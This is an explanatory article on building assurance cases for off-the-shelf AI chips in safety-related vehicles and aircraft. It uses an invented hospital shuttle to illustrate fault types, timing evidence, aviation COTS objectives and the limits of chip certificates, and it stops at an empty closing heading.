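# Assurance arguments for AI hardware in safety-related systems

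## AI chips, how they fail, and what an assurance case is

AI-enabling hardware is the chip, or group of chips, that runs a trained AI model. In a car, an aircraft or a medical scanner, the model is usually a neural network, which uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the positions of any pedestrians. Training sets the numbers by which the network multiplies (its weights) and normally happens beforehand on other machines. The chip in the vehicle only has to do the arithmetic correctly, and soon enough, for every image that arrives.

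Most developers buy this chip off the shelf and never see its internal design. If a wrong or late result could injure someone, they need grounds for relying on a part they did not make. They usually set out these grounds in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system and the argument and evidence that support it. Ashmore and Sharp (2020), in *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, observed that researchers working on safe AI had paid comparatively little attention to the hardware, although the AI cannot work correctly unless the hardware does.

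A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h and has to brake when its camera shows a pedestrian ahead. At top speed it covers about 5.6 m every second. Its designers allow 100 ms between the capture of an image and the neural network's output.

### What the chip contains

A system-on-chip (SoC) puts many of the parts that a desktop computer spreads over a circuit board onto one piece of silicon. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (Pathak, 2025) describes a recent example, Thor, which NVIDIA sells in versions for robots and for cars. The larger robot version has 14 general-purpose processor cores, which run the operating system and ordinary programs. An accelerator, a processor that does many multiplications in parallel, handles the heavy arithmetic. Thor's main accelerator is a graphics processor (GPU) with 2,560 small cores and 96 tensor cores,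 units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

Each processor core has 64 KB of very fast memory for data and 1 MB of somewhat slower memory, and all the cores share another 16 MB. These memories are caches, which hold copies of whatever the cores used recently. Everything else, including the weights of a large network, is stored in external memory, on separate chips beside the SoC. These chips hold up to 128 GB in total and exchange at most 273 GB per second with the SoC. The interconnect, made of wires and switches, carries data between the cores, accelerators and memory, which all compete for its capacity.

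Firmware is the low-level software, mostly written by the chip's maker, that starts the chip and controls settings such as its clock speeds. A Thor user can choose among power modes that cap the clock frequencies and the number of active cores, so a timing test in one mode is weak evidence about timing in another. Some SoCs also contain a safety island, an isolated part of the chip that monitors the rest for faults and responds to them. Thor's safety island has its own clock, power and memory, and the automotive development kit from NVIDIA (2025) adds a separate safety microcontroller.

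### One image through the chip

CleanTechnica's *Tesla's New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) traces a camera image through an older driving chip. The image goes into external memory, back onto the chip for clean-up, and then into the accelerator's own small memory. The shuttle's images take much the same route, and a wrong or late result can start at any point along it.

1. The camera sends raw pixel values to the chip, which writes them to external memory. A bad connector can lose part of the image, and a software slip can leave the previous image in its place.
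2. An image signal processor turns the raw values into a full-colour picture and removes noise. A wrong setting here alters every picture the network receives.
3. A processor core or the GPU shrinks the picture to the network's input size and rescales its numbers. If the rescaling differs from the one in training, every input is slightly off.
4. The accelerator fetches the picture and the weights through the interconnect. Traffic from other programs can hold this up. A flipped bit in a stored weight does more lasting harm, since it affects every later image until something reloads the weight.
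5. The accelerator works through the network layer by layer. A defective multiplier gives wrong sums, and an overheated chip lowers its clock speed and finishes late.
6. A processor core converts the raw output into positions and throws away detections below a confidence threshold. One wrong number can discard a real pedestrian, and the operating system may interrupt the core to do something else.
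7. The core sends the result to the brake controller, over a link that can itself lose or delay the message.

Running the network (step 5) can account for a small or large part of the total delay. On the small vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the network took 2.5 ms of a median 59.5 ms from camera to motor signal, while the camera link took 27.4 ms. In *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025), the network took 38 of 57 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Because the developer can't guess which case applies, they have to time the whole path on the real equipment.

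Typical response times are also a poor guide to the slowest ones. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed a standard image network over 100,000 frames on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor, and found that the slowest frames took up to 4.4 times the median. If the invented shuttle had a median of 40 ms and the same spread, its slowest answer would take 176 ms, and the shuttle would roll almost a metre in that time. Competition for shared parts can cause far greater slowdowns. In *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) describe a research chip they built and measured. A background data transfer made a time-critical task on it 225 times slower until they turned on the chip's traffic controls.

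### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. For example, a particle could disturb a memory cell in the shuttle's chip (the fault), leaving a wrong number in one weight (the error), so that the chip reports an empty road when a pedestrian is crossing (the failure). A correct answer that arrives after its deadline is also a failure, because a specification covers performance as well as function.

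Many errors do not change a neural network's answer. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, and the answer will almost certainly stay the same. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent instead turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to dominate any sum that includes it. A fault can also lie dormant, causing no error until a program uses the defective part. The most troublesome outcome for safety is silent data corruption, in which the chip delivers a wrong result without reporting an error. Operators of large data centres also have to deal with this problem.

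What counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. A list that omits the pedestrian is a failure of the chip, but it is still an internal error for the shuttle as a whole, and a separate obstacle sensor might trigger the brakes.

### Random and systematic faults

Random hardware faults occur in individual parts at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate how often they occur across a large number of parts. Some faults are temporary. For example, a particle can flip a bit in a memory cell, which works normally again once new data is written to it. Others are permanent, such as when years of heat and current wear out a transistor.

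A systematic fault comes from a mistake in design, configuration or manufacture. Every chip with the same mistake has the fault, and the same conditions trigger it each time. For example, a multiplier might give the wrong product for one rare pair of inputs, or a chip might use a cache setting that nobody tested with the final software. Ashmore and Sharp also point to microcode, the maker's instructions inside a processor core, because an update can change how the core behaves after testing.

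Random faults and design bugs need different remedies. Comparing the outputs of two identical chips will usually expose a random bit flip, because the particle that causes it hits only one of them, but it will not expose a design bug that makes both chips give the same wrong answer. The distinction is not completely sharp, because tiny manufacturing imperfections make chips of the same design vary in power use and timing. For that reason, Ashmore and Sharp see value in at least some testing of every chip.

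An aircraft incident suggests how the two kinds can combine. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched without command at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet of altitude. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the US investigators' records, lists 22 people with minor injuries. The suspected source was a flight-control computer, which is not an AI chip. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The United Nations aviation agency's paper *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (ICAO, 2025) describes the mechanism as a single event upset, in which radiation disturbs stored data. That is a random fault, but the aircraft had the newest version of the computer's software, and Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* reports Airbus's finding that returning to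 the previous version eliminates the risk.

If that account is right, radiation caused the initial fault and the software design determined whether it mattered. The account is still provisional. In its preliminary assessment, Airbus treats the software design as a possible contributing factor, and the investigators describe their work as ongoing. Even so, a developer who had only counted particle strikes would have missed the part of the problem that a software change could fix.

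### Why the buyer cannot simply inspect the chip

Research for the US aviation regulator, FAA (2017), explains that reviewers cannot examine the internal design of off-the-shelf parts because the makers do not develop them to aviation's standards, and they keep their development data proprietary. Opening the package would not help the buyer much more. The driving chip Tesla presented in 2019 has 6 billion transistors, and seeing their shapes under a microscope does little to show that they compute correctly.

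Testing a chip from outside also has limits. A single 32-bit multiplier accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. Many networks use 8-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible pairs and can be tested in an instant. Even then, the result may depend on the temperature, the supply voltage and whatever else the chip is doing at that moment. An open design, such as the one Garofalo and colleagues published, lets anyone search it for mistakes, but the files would not show a defect in an individual chip.

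A developer cannot make up for this with a very well-tested model. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), published by a British professional network for safety-critical systems, distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. The algorithm is the procedure, here the trained network, and the computation is its physical embodiment, including the supporting software and the hardware. Accuracy tests on a developer's workstation assess the algorithm, but the shuttle's passengers depend on the computation. A network that finds every pedestrian in a million test images can still miss one in the street if the chip has lost part of the image or corrupted a weight. Good hardware cannot make up for a bad model either, because it will reproduce the model's mistakes.

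### The parts of an assurance case

Since direct inspection will not settle the matter, the developer has to argue from indirect evidence. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* compares the result to a case in a courtroom. At the top stands a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. The argument gives the reasons for believing it, often by splitting it into smaller claims, and the splitting continues until each small claim rests on evidence such as test results or an analysis. For the invented shuttle, a very small piece of such a case might read:

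- Claim: the chip delivers its list of pedestrians within 100 ms of the capture of every image.
- Argument: the longest delay in testing, plus a margin for conditions that the tests left out, is below 100 ms.
- Evidence: timing logs for one million images, from the shuttle's own chip with its final settings and software, with a longest delay of 71 ms.

The weak point is the middle line, because a margin of 29 ms may not be enough. If the engineers made the logs in winter, a hot chip in July may run slower than anything they recorded, and testing more winter images would not settle the question. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) therefore calls for stating assumptions openly and justifying any difference between the conditions of the evidence and those of the claim. It also calls for keeping the case up to date for as long as the system is in use.

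The amount of evidence needed depends on what a failure could do, so industries grade the required rigour in integrity levels. For cars, ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well they could control it. Aircraft developers use design assurance levels (DAL), which run in the opposite direction, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Chip makers cite these grades in their advertising. NVIDIA states that Thor supports uses up to ASIL D, which means a developer may be able to build a system of that grade with the chip, but does not certify any particular shuttle.

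### What security protects

Avižienis and colleagues classify malicious faults in the same scheme as accidental ones, and they define security by three properties. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure, such as someone copying the shuttle's weights or its pictures of passers-by without permission. Integrity is the absence of unauthorised alteration, so that the weights on the chip remain the ones the developer installed. (This sense of integrity is unrelated to integrity levels.) Availability is readiness to provide correct service to authorised users, which an attacker could disrupt by flooding the chip with work.

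Losses of availability and integrity are familiar problems for safety engineers. Ashmore and Sharp note that a chip that an attacker has disabled presents the same situation as a broken chip, and the same backup can deal with both. Lost integrity looks like any other wrong output, and a safety mechanism can catch it if there is some way to check the output. They consider confidentiality very difficult to protect. Stealing a copy of the weights doesn't change how the shuttle drives, so a monitor that checks only for wrong or late answers won't detect the theft.

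## Setting the claims and linking activities to them

A claim such as "the chip is safe" is too vague to argue for, because it leaves open what the chip has to do, in which conditions, and what may happen when it breaks. Ashmore and Sharp replace it with four narrower claims:

- The hardware will work in general.
- The hardware will work in unlikely situations.
- The system will detect errors.
- The system will protect information.

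They use "errors" to mean failures to work, which is looser than the usual sense of a wrong internal state. Strength in one claim can partly make up for weakness in another. No developer can foresee every unlikely situation, so the system has to detect the failures that remain. How much detection helps depends on what the system can do after it detects a failure. A slow vehicle can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the aircraft's developers need much stronger evidence that the hardware will keep working.

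### The shuttle's claims

The invented shuttle's camera takes 20 images a second, one every 50 ms. The pedestrian-detection network runs on an off-the-shelf SoC. The designers allow 100 ms between capture and output. The camera and its link may use up to 50 ms of this, and the chip has the other 50 ms, counted from when the complete image is in its memory. The chip processes one image at a time, so if it regularly took longer than 50 ms, it would have to skip images or fall increasingly behind.

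The designers have set a target of ASIL C for the hardware, one grade below the strictest. (A real team would have to derive the grade from a hazard analysis.) When the shuttle can no longer rely on its own results, it enters its safe state by braking to a stop and staying there. This makes the hardware argument much easier, because a chip that stops producing output does little harm, provided that some other part detects the failure and applies the brakes.

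The top claim is that the SoC, running release 1.0 of the shuttle's software with the recorded settings, supports braking for pedestrians to ASIL C and keeps the shuttle's information secure. Four subclaims give it content:

- **In general:** for images from ordinary service, the SoC delivers the same detections as the reference network that the team tested, within a stated tolerance and within 50 ms.
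- **In unlikely situations:** it still does so at the extremes of temperature and supply voltage that its maker allows, with every other program at full load, and when the camera sends damaged images.
- **Detecting errors:** if a hardware fault makes the result wrong, late or missing, the shuttle notices and brakes to a stop, and the faults that escape notice are rare enough for ASIL C.
- **Protecting information:** nobody without authorisation can alter the software, weights or settings, or copy the weights or the stored images.

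These subclaims cover only whether the chip matches the reference network, so the shuttle needs a separate argument that the network itself is good enough for the street.

### Why the claims name the software

The top claim names a software release because Ashmore and Sharp consider it practically impossible to assure an SoC for all possible software. Ashmore and Sharp (2022) give fuller reasons in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, where they distinguish the program (software and data) from the substrate (the physical thing that runs it). A developer who has only the program can count its steps but can't know how long they take. A substrate with no program does nothing that a user could observe, so there is little to assess as right or wrong.

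Getting round this by checking the chip once for all customers would require a list of everything it is supposed to do, and in the 2022 paper, Ashmore and Sharp doubt that anyone could write one. The chip supports many kinds of program, each of which uses only a fraction of it, and its behaviour depends on everything from the physics of its transistors to the instructions that programmers use. They look instead at what the program's developer expects of the chip and how those expectations could be wrong.

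Some wrong expectations are about things the chip can do but isn't doing at the time. For example, the shuttle's developers might expect the network to have most of the memory traffic to itself, which may be true with one set of cache settings and false with another. Other expectations could never be true, for example because the manual describes a feature incorrectly. Developers can usually control the first kind through configuration, but no setting will supply a feature the chip lacks.

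Their example is similar to the shuttle. It is a network that recognises objects in a vehicle's camera images, running on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, an older relative of Thor. Besides its processor cores and GPU, the Xavier has two accelerators built for neural networks. A developer new to this combination may find the program running on a part they did not expect, which may even change with the workload. Timing results from the GPU would then be poor evidence of the program's timing in the vehicle.

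Suppose release 1.1 of the shuttle's software adds a program that monitors the doors and leaves the pedestrian network unchanged. The new program competes with the network for memory, so the old timing results no longer show whether the chip meets its 50 ms limit. The tests of the network's arithmetic may well remain valid if the team can show that the network still runs on the same accelerator with the same settings.

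### From aircraft processors to 28 activities

Ashmore and Sharp started from aviation, which already had to deal with multi-core processors. Aircraft developers wanted the extra computing power, and many single-core processors were becoming obsolete. But programs on different cores compete for shared parts, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Assuring these processors in aviation has four main aspects: controlling the configuration, understanding and limiting interference, verifying the software on the processor itself, and building protections outside the processor.

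Ashmore and Sharp think this is not enough for AI-enabling hardware, because a SoC is much more complex than the multi-core processors in question and the aviation guidance covers chance events but not attackers. They keep the four aspects as a framework and fit nine topics into it, including logging, safety islands and hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in the chip). Six of the nine topics come under verifying behaviour, which suggests that assurance relies heavily on testing when the design cannot be inspected.

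The paper then lists 28 activities and marks which claims each one supports, directly or indirectly. For instance, documenting and justifying the configuration directly supports both claims about working and indirectly supports detection and protection. That seems reasonable, because the right cache settings help the chip finish on time, but a record of those settings helps detection only when something such as a monitor uses it to spot a change.

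There are 33 direct and 30 indirect marks in all, and configuration is the only activity with a mark for every claim. Three activities give only indirect support: partial control of the supply chain, analysing the effects of logging, and a history of previous use. The low rating for previous use matters when a vendor cites millions of units in service, since most of those units ran other software.

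Most activities support more than one claim. The table lists each one under the claim it most clearly supports, based on Ashmore and Sharp's explanation. "Host" means the hardware on which the team develops the network, and "target" means the hardware in the vehicle.

| Claim | Activities |
|---|---|
| The hardware works in general | Document and justify the configuration; manage microcode updates; measure interference between the real applications; compare host and target using simple models; check the effects of numerical precision; run the data sets on the target, either in full or by sample; test the inputs expected in service; test every individual chip |
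| It works in unlikely situations | Look for possible interference on paper; run "enemy processes", programs written to cause interference; check whether parallel calculation changes the result; look for inputs and bit patterns that slow the chip down; spread tests across all acceptable inputs; test inputs that result from failures elsewhere; check whether logging causes delays |
| The system detects errors | Check the configuration during operation; examine whether the safety island is independent and whether it works; use several AI channels; combine an AI channel with a conventional one |
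| The system protects information | Control debug features; test inputs that an attacker might supply; control the supply chain as far as possible |

Ashmore and Sharp list three more activities without explaining them: the history of previous use, monitoring the maker's errata (its published lists of known defects), and wrapping IP cores. Wrapping normally means surrounding a bought-in block of circuitry with logic that restricts what it can do. A chip's designer can do that, but the buyer of a finished SoC generally can't.

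The upper two rows are by far the longest. Ashmore and Sharp acknowledge that much of their discussion is about preventing faults, and that tolerating them is usually handled in the design of the whole system. The shuttle's team should therefore expect to find much of its evidence about detection outside the chip, for example in the brake controller.

Its authors say the scheme covers only finished, off-the-shelf parts, so it leaves out whatever the maker did during design and manufacture. None of the 28 activities involves examining how the maker checked its own multipliers, for example, although a good record there would be relevant to both claims about working. The authors wrote in 2020 that much work remained before all the activities would be well understood and routine in engineering practice. They did not try the full set on a real system, and in 2022 they said detailed worked examples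 were still to be done.

### Two objectives for hardware

Other groups have divided the problem differently. The objectives that SCSC published in 2022 cover an entire autonomous system, from its training data to its behaviour among people, and two of them concern the computing hardware. The objective of COM5-1 is for developers to use appropriate hardware standards. COM5-2 reads: "Hardware misbehaviour does not result in incorrect outputs from the algorithm."

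According to the explanation of COM5-1, existing standards may be hard to apply to GPUs and complex SoCs, and developers may first have to find out how predictable such hardware is. COM5-2 covers bit flips caused by radiation, differences in numerical precision between development and operational hardware, and GPUs that give varying results even though nothing in the algorithm is random. It also covers sharing the hardware with other programs, and chips that can switch between operating modes. For these chips, the developer has to show that enough computing resources remain for the algorithm to finish in time.

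COM5-2 is useful because it focuses on the outcome that matters to the shuttle's passengers, which is that no wrong list of pedestrians reaches the brakes, whether the cause is a particle or a cache setting. The SCSC scheme also makes it easier to weigh hardware problems against other possible problems, such as poor training data.

The drawback is that the objectives don't show most of the hardware work. When Ashmore and Sharp compared their 2022 topics with the previous edition of the SCSC objectives, eight topics about the substrate corresponded to only two of nineteen objectives. A team could study bit flips, record COM5-2 as satisfied and never consider late results, which are mentioned only in the explanation. Neither objective covers someone copying the weights. COM5-1 also depends heavily on how a team interprets the word "appropriate". SCSC expects users to justify how they interpret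 such words, and says that its objectives are not yet "proven through use".

### Arguing from properties

Aviation researchers have tried to find properties that all hardware should have, whatever the technology. The FAA's *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2017), a research draft and not official policy, proposes three steps. The developer first builds a model of the component, which for an off-the-shelf chip has to rely on the limited data in the datasheet. The developer then shows that the component has certain attributes, such as performing its intended function and continuing to do so over its lifetime, and finally that these attributes are consistent with one another. There are four attributes, and combining them in pairs gives six such properties.

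In *Assurance Strategy for New Computing Platforms in Safety-Critical Avionics*, Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist (2019) turned ideas of this kind into an assurance case with three "overarching properties". Intent means that someone has properly captured what the product should do. Correctness means that the product does it. Acceptability means that the parts of the product not needed for its function cause no unacceptable harm. The developer argues for each property twice, for the chip alone and for the chip on its circuit board, which makes six subclaims.

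To see whether these six cover the ground, they sorted eight objectives for off-the-shelf chips from a European regulatory proposal. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has since adopted the proposal as EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*. The objectives fill every cell:

| Property | Chip on its own | Chip on its board |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Assess complexity; guard critical settings against accidental change | Define the intended function and interfaces |
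| Correctness | Manage the supply and use of components; justify any use outside the maker's limits | Deal with unqualified microcode |
| Acceptability | Assess errata; analyse failure modes | Analyse failure modes |

Forsberg and colleagues work through five steps for each objective. Suppose the shuttle's designers wanted to run their SoC 10 °C hotter than its maker allows:

1. They choose the level, here the chip on its own.
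2. They choose the property, here correctness.
3. They rewrite the objective as a conclusion: the chip is reliable and technically suitable at the higher temperature.
4. They support the conclusion with a primary argument, such as reliability calculations for that temperature.
5. They add a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the primary argument. For example, independent reviewers may have checked the calculations.

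The confidence argument is the most valuable part of this method because it addresses doubts separately, but it is also the part that is difficult to apply to neural networks. For machine learning, Forsberg and colleagues add the objective that the developer should quantify the probability of an undetected misleading error and show that it is acceptable for the function. They use statistical testing as the primary argument. For the confidence argument, they wonder whether more testing would help and instead suggest a second, different processing channel, which they leave to future research.

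Assigning objectives to the chip or the board takes some care. One line of the paper assigns the machine-learning objective to the chip on its own, but the paper's reasoning and diagram put it at board level. Board level makes more sense because a network's errors depend on what it is used for. The diagram makes such mistakes easy to find.

For a SoC, acceptability improves on the four claims because a developer arguing for it has to account for the video encoders, network ports and debug circuits that a chip like the shuttle's includes but the shuttle never uses. The three properties are less suited to security, since none of them refers to an attacker and secrecy has no obvious place among them. Error detection has no branch of its own, so a reader has to look for it under failure modes. Forsberg and colleagues develop only the argument for the chip's initial approval, not the one for its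 continued airworthiness.

The property-based approach is still under development. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply it to a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. They call the third property innocuity instead of acceptability. They chose the strictest assurance level to give their arguments a hard test. Their arguments treat the neural network as a software component, so a developer would still need something like the 28 activities for the chip that runs it.

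The four claims are the better top level for the shuttle because they include detection and security from the start. The team can also borrow the question about unused parts, and it should write a confidence argument wherever the evidence is limited.

### Whether a table of activities is an argument

A sceptical assessor could object that Ashmore and Sharp's table isn't an argument. A mark in the table links an activity to a claim regardless of how the activity turned out. The shuttle's team could run its enemy processes, find that some results take 70 ms, and still truthfully report that it had carried out the activity.

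The marks alone also cannot establish whether a claim is supported, because the table does not show how many direct marks a claim needs or whether several activities share a weakness, such as having taken place only in a cool laboratory.

The objection is right, and Ashmore and Sharp more or less concede it. They warn against reading the table too favourably. They describe their work as a signpost towards a compelling argument, and their title refers only to "elements" of one.

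The table is still useful for planning and finding gaps. If the record of the chip's settings turns out to be wrong, its row shows at once that all four claims have lost some support. In a large diagram, the same record might appear in four distant branches, and an engineer in a hurry could miss one. A diagram also doesn't guarantee a good argument. Some of the branches that Forsberg and colleagues draw end in a box for a document review, with no indication of how thorough the review must be. They admit that the hard part is knowing when the arguments are sufficient.

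To turn a row into an argument, the team has to add the result, the reason it supports the claim, and whatever could still make the claim false. For the enemy processes, with invented figures, that might look like this:

- **Claim:** other programs on the SoC cannot delay the list of pedestrians beyond 50 ms.
- **Evidence:** with enemy processes running for 24 hours, the chip handled 1,728,000 images and took at most 41 ms for any of them.
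- **Reason:** the enemy processes load every known shared part of the chip more heavily than the shuttle's own programs can.
- **Remaining doubt:** the chip may have a shared part that its maker has not documented.

The team can act on the last line by asking the maker for a complete list of shared parts, though it may not get one. It can also add a timer outside the chip that applies the brakes whenever a result is late, so that passenger safety no longer depends on the timing claim alone.

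## Choosing the chip, obtaining its maker's evidence and fixing its configuration

Much of the evidence for the four claims has to come from the chip's maker, and a customer has the most influence over a maker before placing an order. Aviation regulators presume that the maker built the chip for other markets, so most of the assurance work falls to the buyer. In the car industry, some makers develop chips for safety-related use and supply part of the argument with them. The shuttle's team can use aviation practice to list its own tasks, and car industry practice to list the documents to request from the maker.

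### Eight steps from aviation

EASA's AMC 20-152A sets eight objectives for complex commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) chips. Meeting them is one accepted way to comply with the regulations, and an aircraft developer may propose another. The objectives apply at DAL A, B and C, with several exemptions at DAL C. They aren't mandatory for road vehicles, but they work well as a procedure, and the invented shuttle's team goes through all eight.

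1. **Classify the complexity (COTS-1).** A chip is complex if it has interacting functional elements, many modes, and settings that change how data flows or how parts share resources. It is also complex if it contains, for example, a multi-core or graphics processor, which settles the matter for the shuttle's SoC. Functions that the buyer never intends to use still count. The written classification supports no claim by itself, but it commits the team to the other seven steps, since EASA considers it impractical to verify every configuration of a complex chip.

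2. **Manage the component (COTS-2).** The buyer needs a process for selecting, qualifying and tracking the chip, with access to the manual, the datasheet, the errata and news of any changes by the maker. At DAL A and B the buyer also has to consider the chip's maturity, because users have had less time to find the bugs in a new one. The evidence is a list of approved part numbers and document versions. All four claims depend on it, since test results from one revision of the silicon may not hold for the next.

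3. **Stay within the datasheet (COTS-3).** A buyer who exceeds the maker's limits has to establish the chip's reliability and suitability without the maker's guarantee. Suppose the shuttle's SoC has a limit of 105 °C and reaches 98 °C on the hottest day of testing. The temperature log supports the claim about unlikely situations, though only for days no hotter than that one.

4. **Deal with microcode (COTS-4).** EASA accepts microcode as part of the chip if the maker supplies it, keeps it under version control and qualifies it together with the chip. If the maker never qualified it, or the buyer modifies it, the buyer has to propose another way to show that it is sound. A statement from the maker naming the qualified version supports the claim that the hardware works in general.

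5. **Assess the errata (COTS-5).** The buyer picks out the known defects that affect the intended use, finds a remedy for each and verifies that the remedy works. In the invented shuttle's case, one of them can make the memory controller return old data when a processor core wakes from sleep. The remedy is to forbid sleep, and the evidence is a test showing that the software really does forbid it. This supports both claims about working.

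6. **Identify the failure modes (COTS-6).** The buyer lists how the functions in use can fail, including common modes, in which one cause disables several things at once. For example, if the accelerator and its monitor share a clock, a clock failure can stop both. The list goes to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, and it supports the claim about detecting errors. AMC 20-152A does not deal with radiation effects, so the team has to add bit flips from other guidance.

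7. **Define the usage (COTS-7).** The buyer describes how it will use the chip and verifies that use, including the interfaces with software and other hardware. At DAL A and B the buyer also has to show that unused functions cannot compromise the ones in use. EASA recommends switching unused functions off and checking that they stay off. The resulting configuration and test results directly support both claims about working.

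8. **Protect critical settings (COTS-8).** A setting is critical if an accidental change to it could stop the hardware from performing its intended function. At DAL A and B the buyer has to develop and verify a response to such a change, which may lie in hardware, software or the wider system. This supports the claim about detecting errors. It gives the claim about protecting information only indirect help, because the objective concerns accidents and an attacker could alter a setting and its monitor together.

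The procedure depends on how much the maker discloses. A team cannot assess an erratum that the maker has not published, and it will struggle to list the failure modes of a circuit that the manual describes in only one paragraph.

### A chip developed for assumed uses

The automotive route gives the buyer more evidence from the maker. A maker sells the same SoC to many customers and cannot design it around one vehicle, so ISO 26262 lets the maker develop it as a "safety element out of context", a part developed for assumed uses. Texas Instruments (2022) describes its Jacinto 7 chips for driver assistance and automated driving this way.

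The maker first imagines a plausible use, such as finding obstacles in camera images, and works out what the vehicle would require of the chip. It then designs the chip to meet those requirements. Where the chip's safety depends on something outside it, the maker writes down an assumption of use, a condition that the customer must meet for the maker's safety claims to hold.

The finished chip comes with a safety manual, which describes its safety mechanisms and how to use them. It also comes with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), which lists the ways each part can fail, how often the maker expects this to happen, and what share of the failures the safety mechanisms catch. The maker also supplies assumptions of use, sometimes hundreds of them, usually in the manual.

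The customer then has to show that every relevant assumption is true in the actual vehicle. Suppose the maker of the shuttle's SoC assumes that an external circuit resets the chip if the supply voltage falls too low. The team has to identify that circuit, lower the voltage on a test bench and record the reset, because marking the assumption "accepted" in a spreadsheet proves only that someone has read it.

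Obtaining these documents can take negotiation. Texas Instruments, for example, requires a nondisclosure agreement before it shares the safety documents for its Jacinto family. The shuttle's team should make sure any such agreement also covers its independent assessor, who would otherwise have to accept the maker's failure analysis without being able to check it.

### What a certificate covers

Many makers also pay an outside body to assess the chip. A current example is TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 088989 0053 Rev. 00* (2025), from a German testing company, for the TDA4VH and related SoCs by Texas Instruments. These chips have accelerators for neural networks. The certificate is dated 11 June 2025 and runs until 9 June 2030, and it has three separate grades:

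| Property | Part of the chip | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic capability, the rigour used to avoid design mistakes | Whole chip | Up to ASIL D |
| Hardware integrity, the protection against random faults | MCU domain, a small isolated group of cores | Up to ASIL D |
| Hardware integrity | Main domain, with the large cores and the AI accelerators | Up to ASIL B |

A neural network on this chip therefore runs in the part with the lowest grade. Summaries in sales material can hide this. Texas Instruments' list of safety documents summarises the certificate of the sister chip TDA4VM as "up to ASIL-D", but *Report on the Certificate Z10 088989 0029 Rev. 00* (Köhnen, 2022) gives that chip's main domain only ASIL B. NVIDIA's 2023 announcement, *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, also reports split grades: assessors found that the company's Orin chip met ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B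 for random ones.

The certificate also covers only the part numbers listed on it. The TDA4VH is permitted only in speed grade T, whereas TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 088989 0051 Rev. 00* (2025) allows four grades for a smaller, related chip. The shuttle's team should check the code printed on the delivered chips against the certificate, character by character.

Within that scope, a certificate is valuable evidence because the assessors look at things that buyers rarely see. Köhnen's list for the TDA4VM includes the maker's failure analysis, fault injection (causing faults on purpose to see what happens), design verification and qualification of the development tools. This helps fill the gap that Ashmore and Sharp's activities leave in covering the maker's own development work.

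Köhnen also requires customers to follow the safety manual, analyse the effect of leaving out any mechanism it describes, and verify every property of the chip that their own safety function needs. Those properties expressly include reaction times, so the certificate is not evidence that the shuttle's SoC can finish an image in 50 ms.

Software needs separate evidence. *Report on the Certificate Z10 088989 0054 Rev. 00* (Zou, 2025) states that the certification of the AM261, a simpler Texas Instruments controller, covers only the hardware. For the Jacinto chips, TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 088989 0032 Rev. 02* covers a library of diagnostic software up to ASIL D. TÜV SÜD's *Confirmation of software component qualification for JACINTO IPC* covers version 11.00.00 of the software that passes messages between processor cores, up to ASIL B, although the maker did not develop this component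 to ISO 26262. A developer who installs a newer version cannot rely on that confirmation without checking what has changed.

Security evidence usually comes from other assessors too. sec-certs, a database of security certificates, has a report on NVIDIA's Orin hypervisor, a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one chip. SGS Brightsight, a Dutch laboratory, completed the evaluation in February 2026. The evaluation covers access and isolation, and provides little evidence about whether the chip computes correctly.

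A certificate for a development process does not cover any specific chip. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Q4B 088989 0009 Rev. 02* confirms that Texas Instruments maintains a management system for developing safety-related hardware. Such a system makes design mistakes less likely, but the certificate does not show that a particular chip was developed under it or is free of bugs. A company can also have individual products certified. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) notes that the processor designer Andes Technology obtained one certificate for its process and others for individual processor cores.

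Who did the inspecting, and how, also matters. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2025) authorises an inspection body that belongs to NVIDIA. Its inspectors judge hardware against NVIDIA's safety manual and requirements for integrators by reviewing documents. They know the chip better than any outsider could, but they work for its maker. A document review can also miss a circuit that the customer drew correctly but built wrongly.

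### China's new condition of approval

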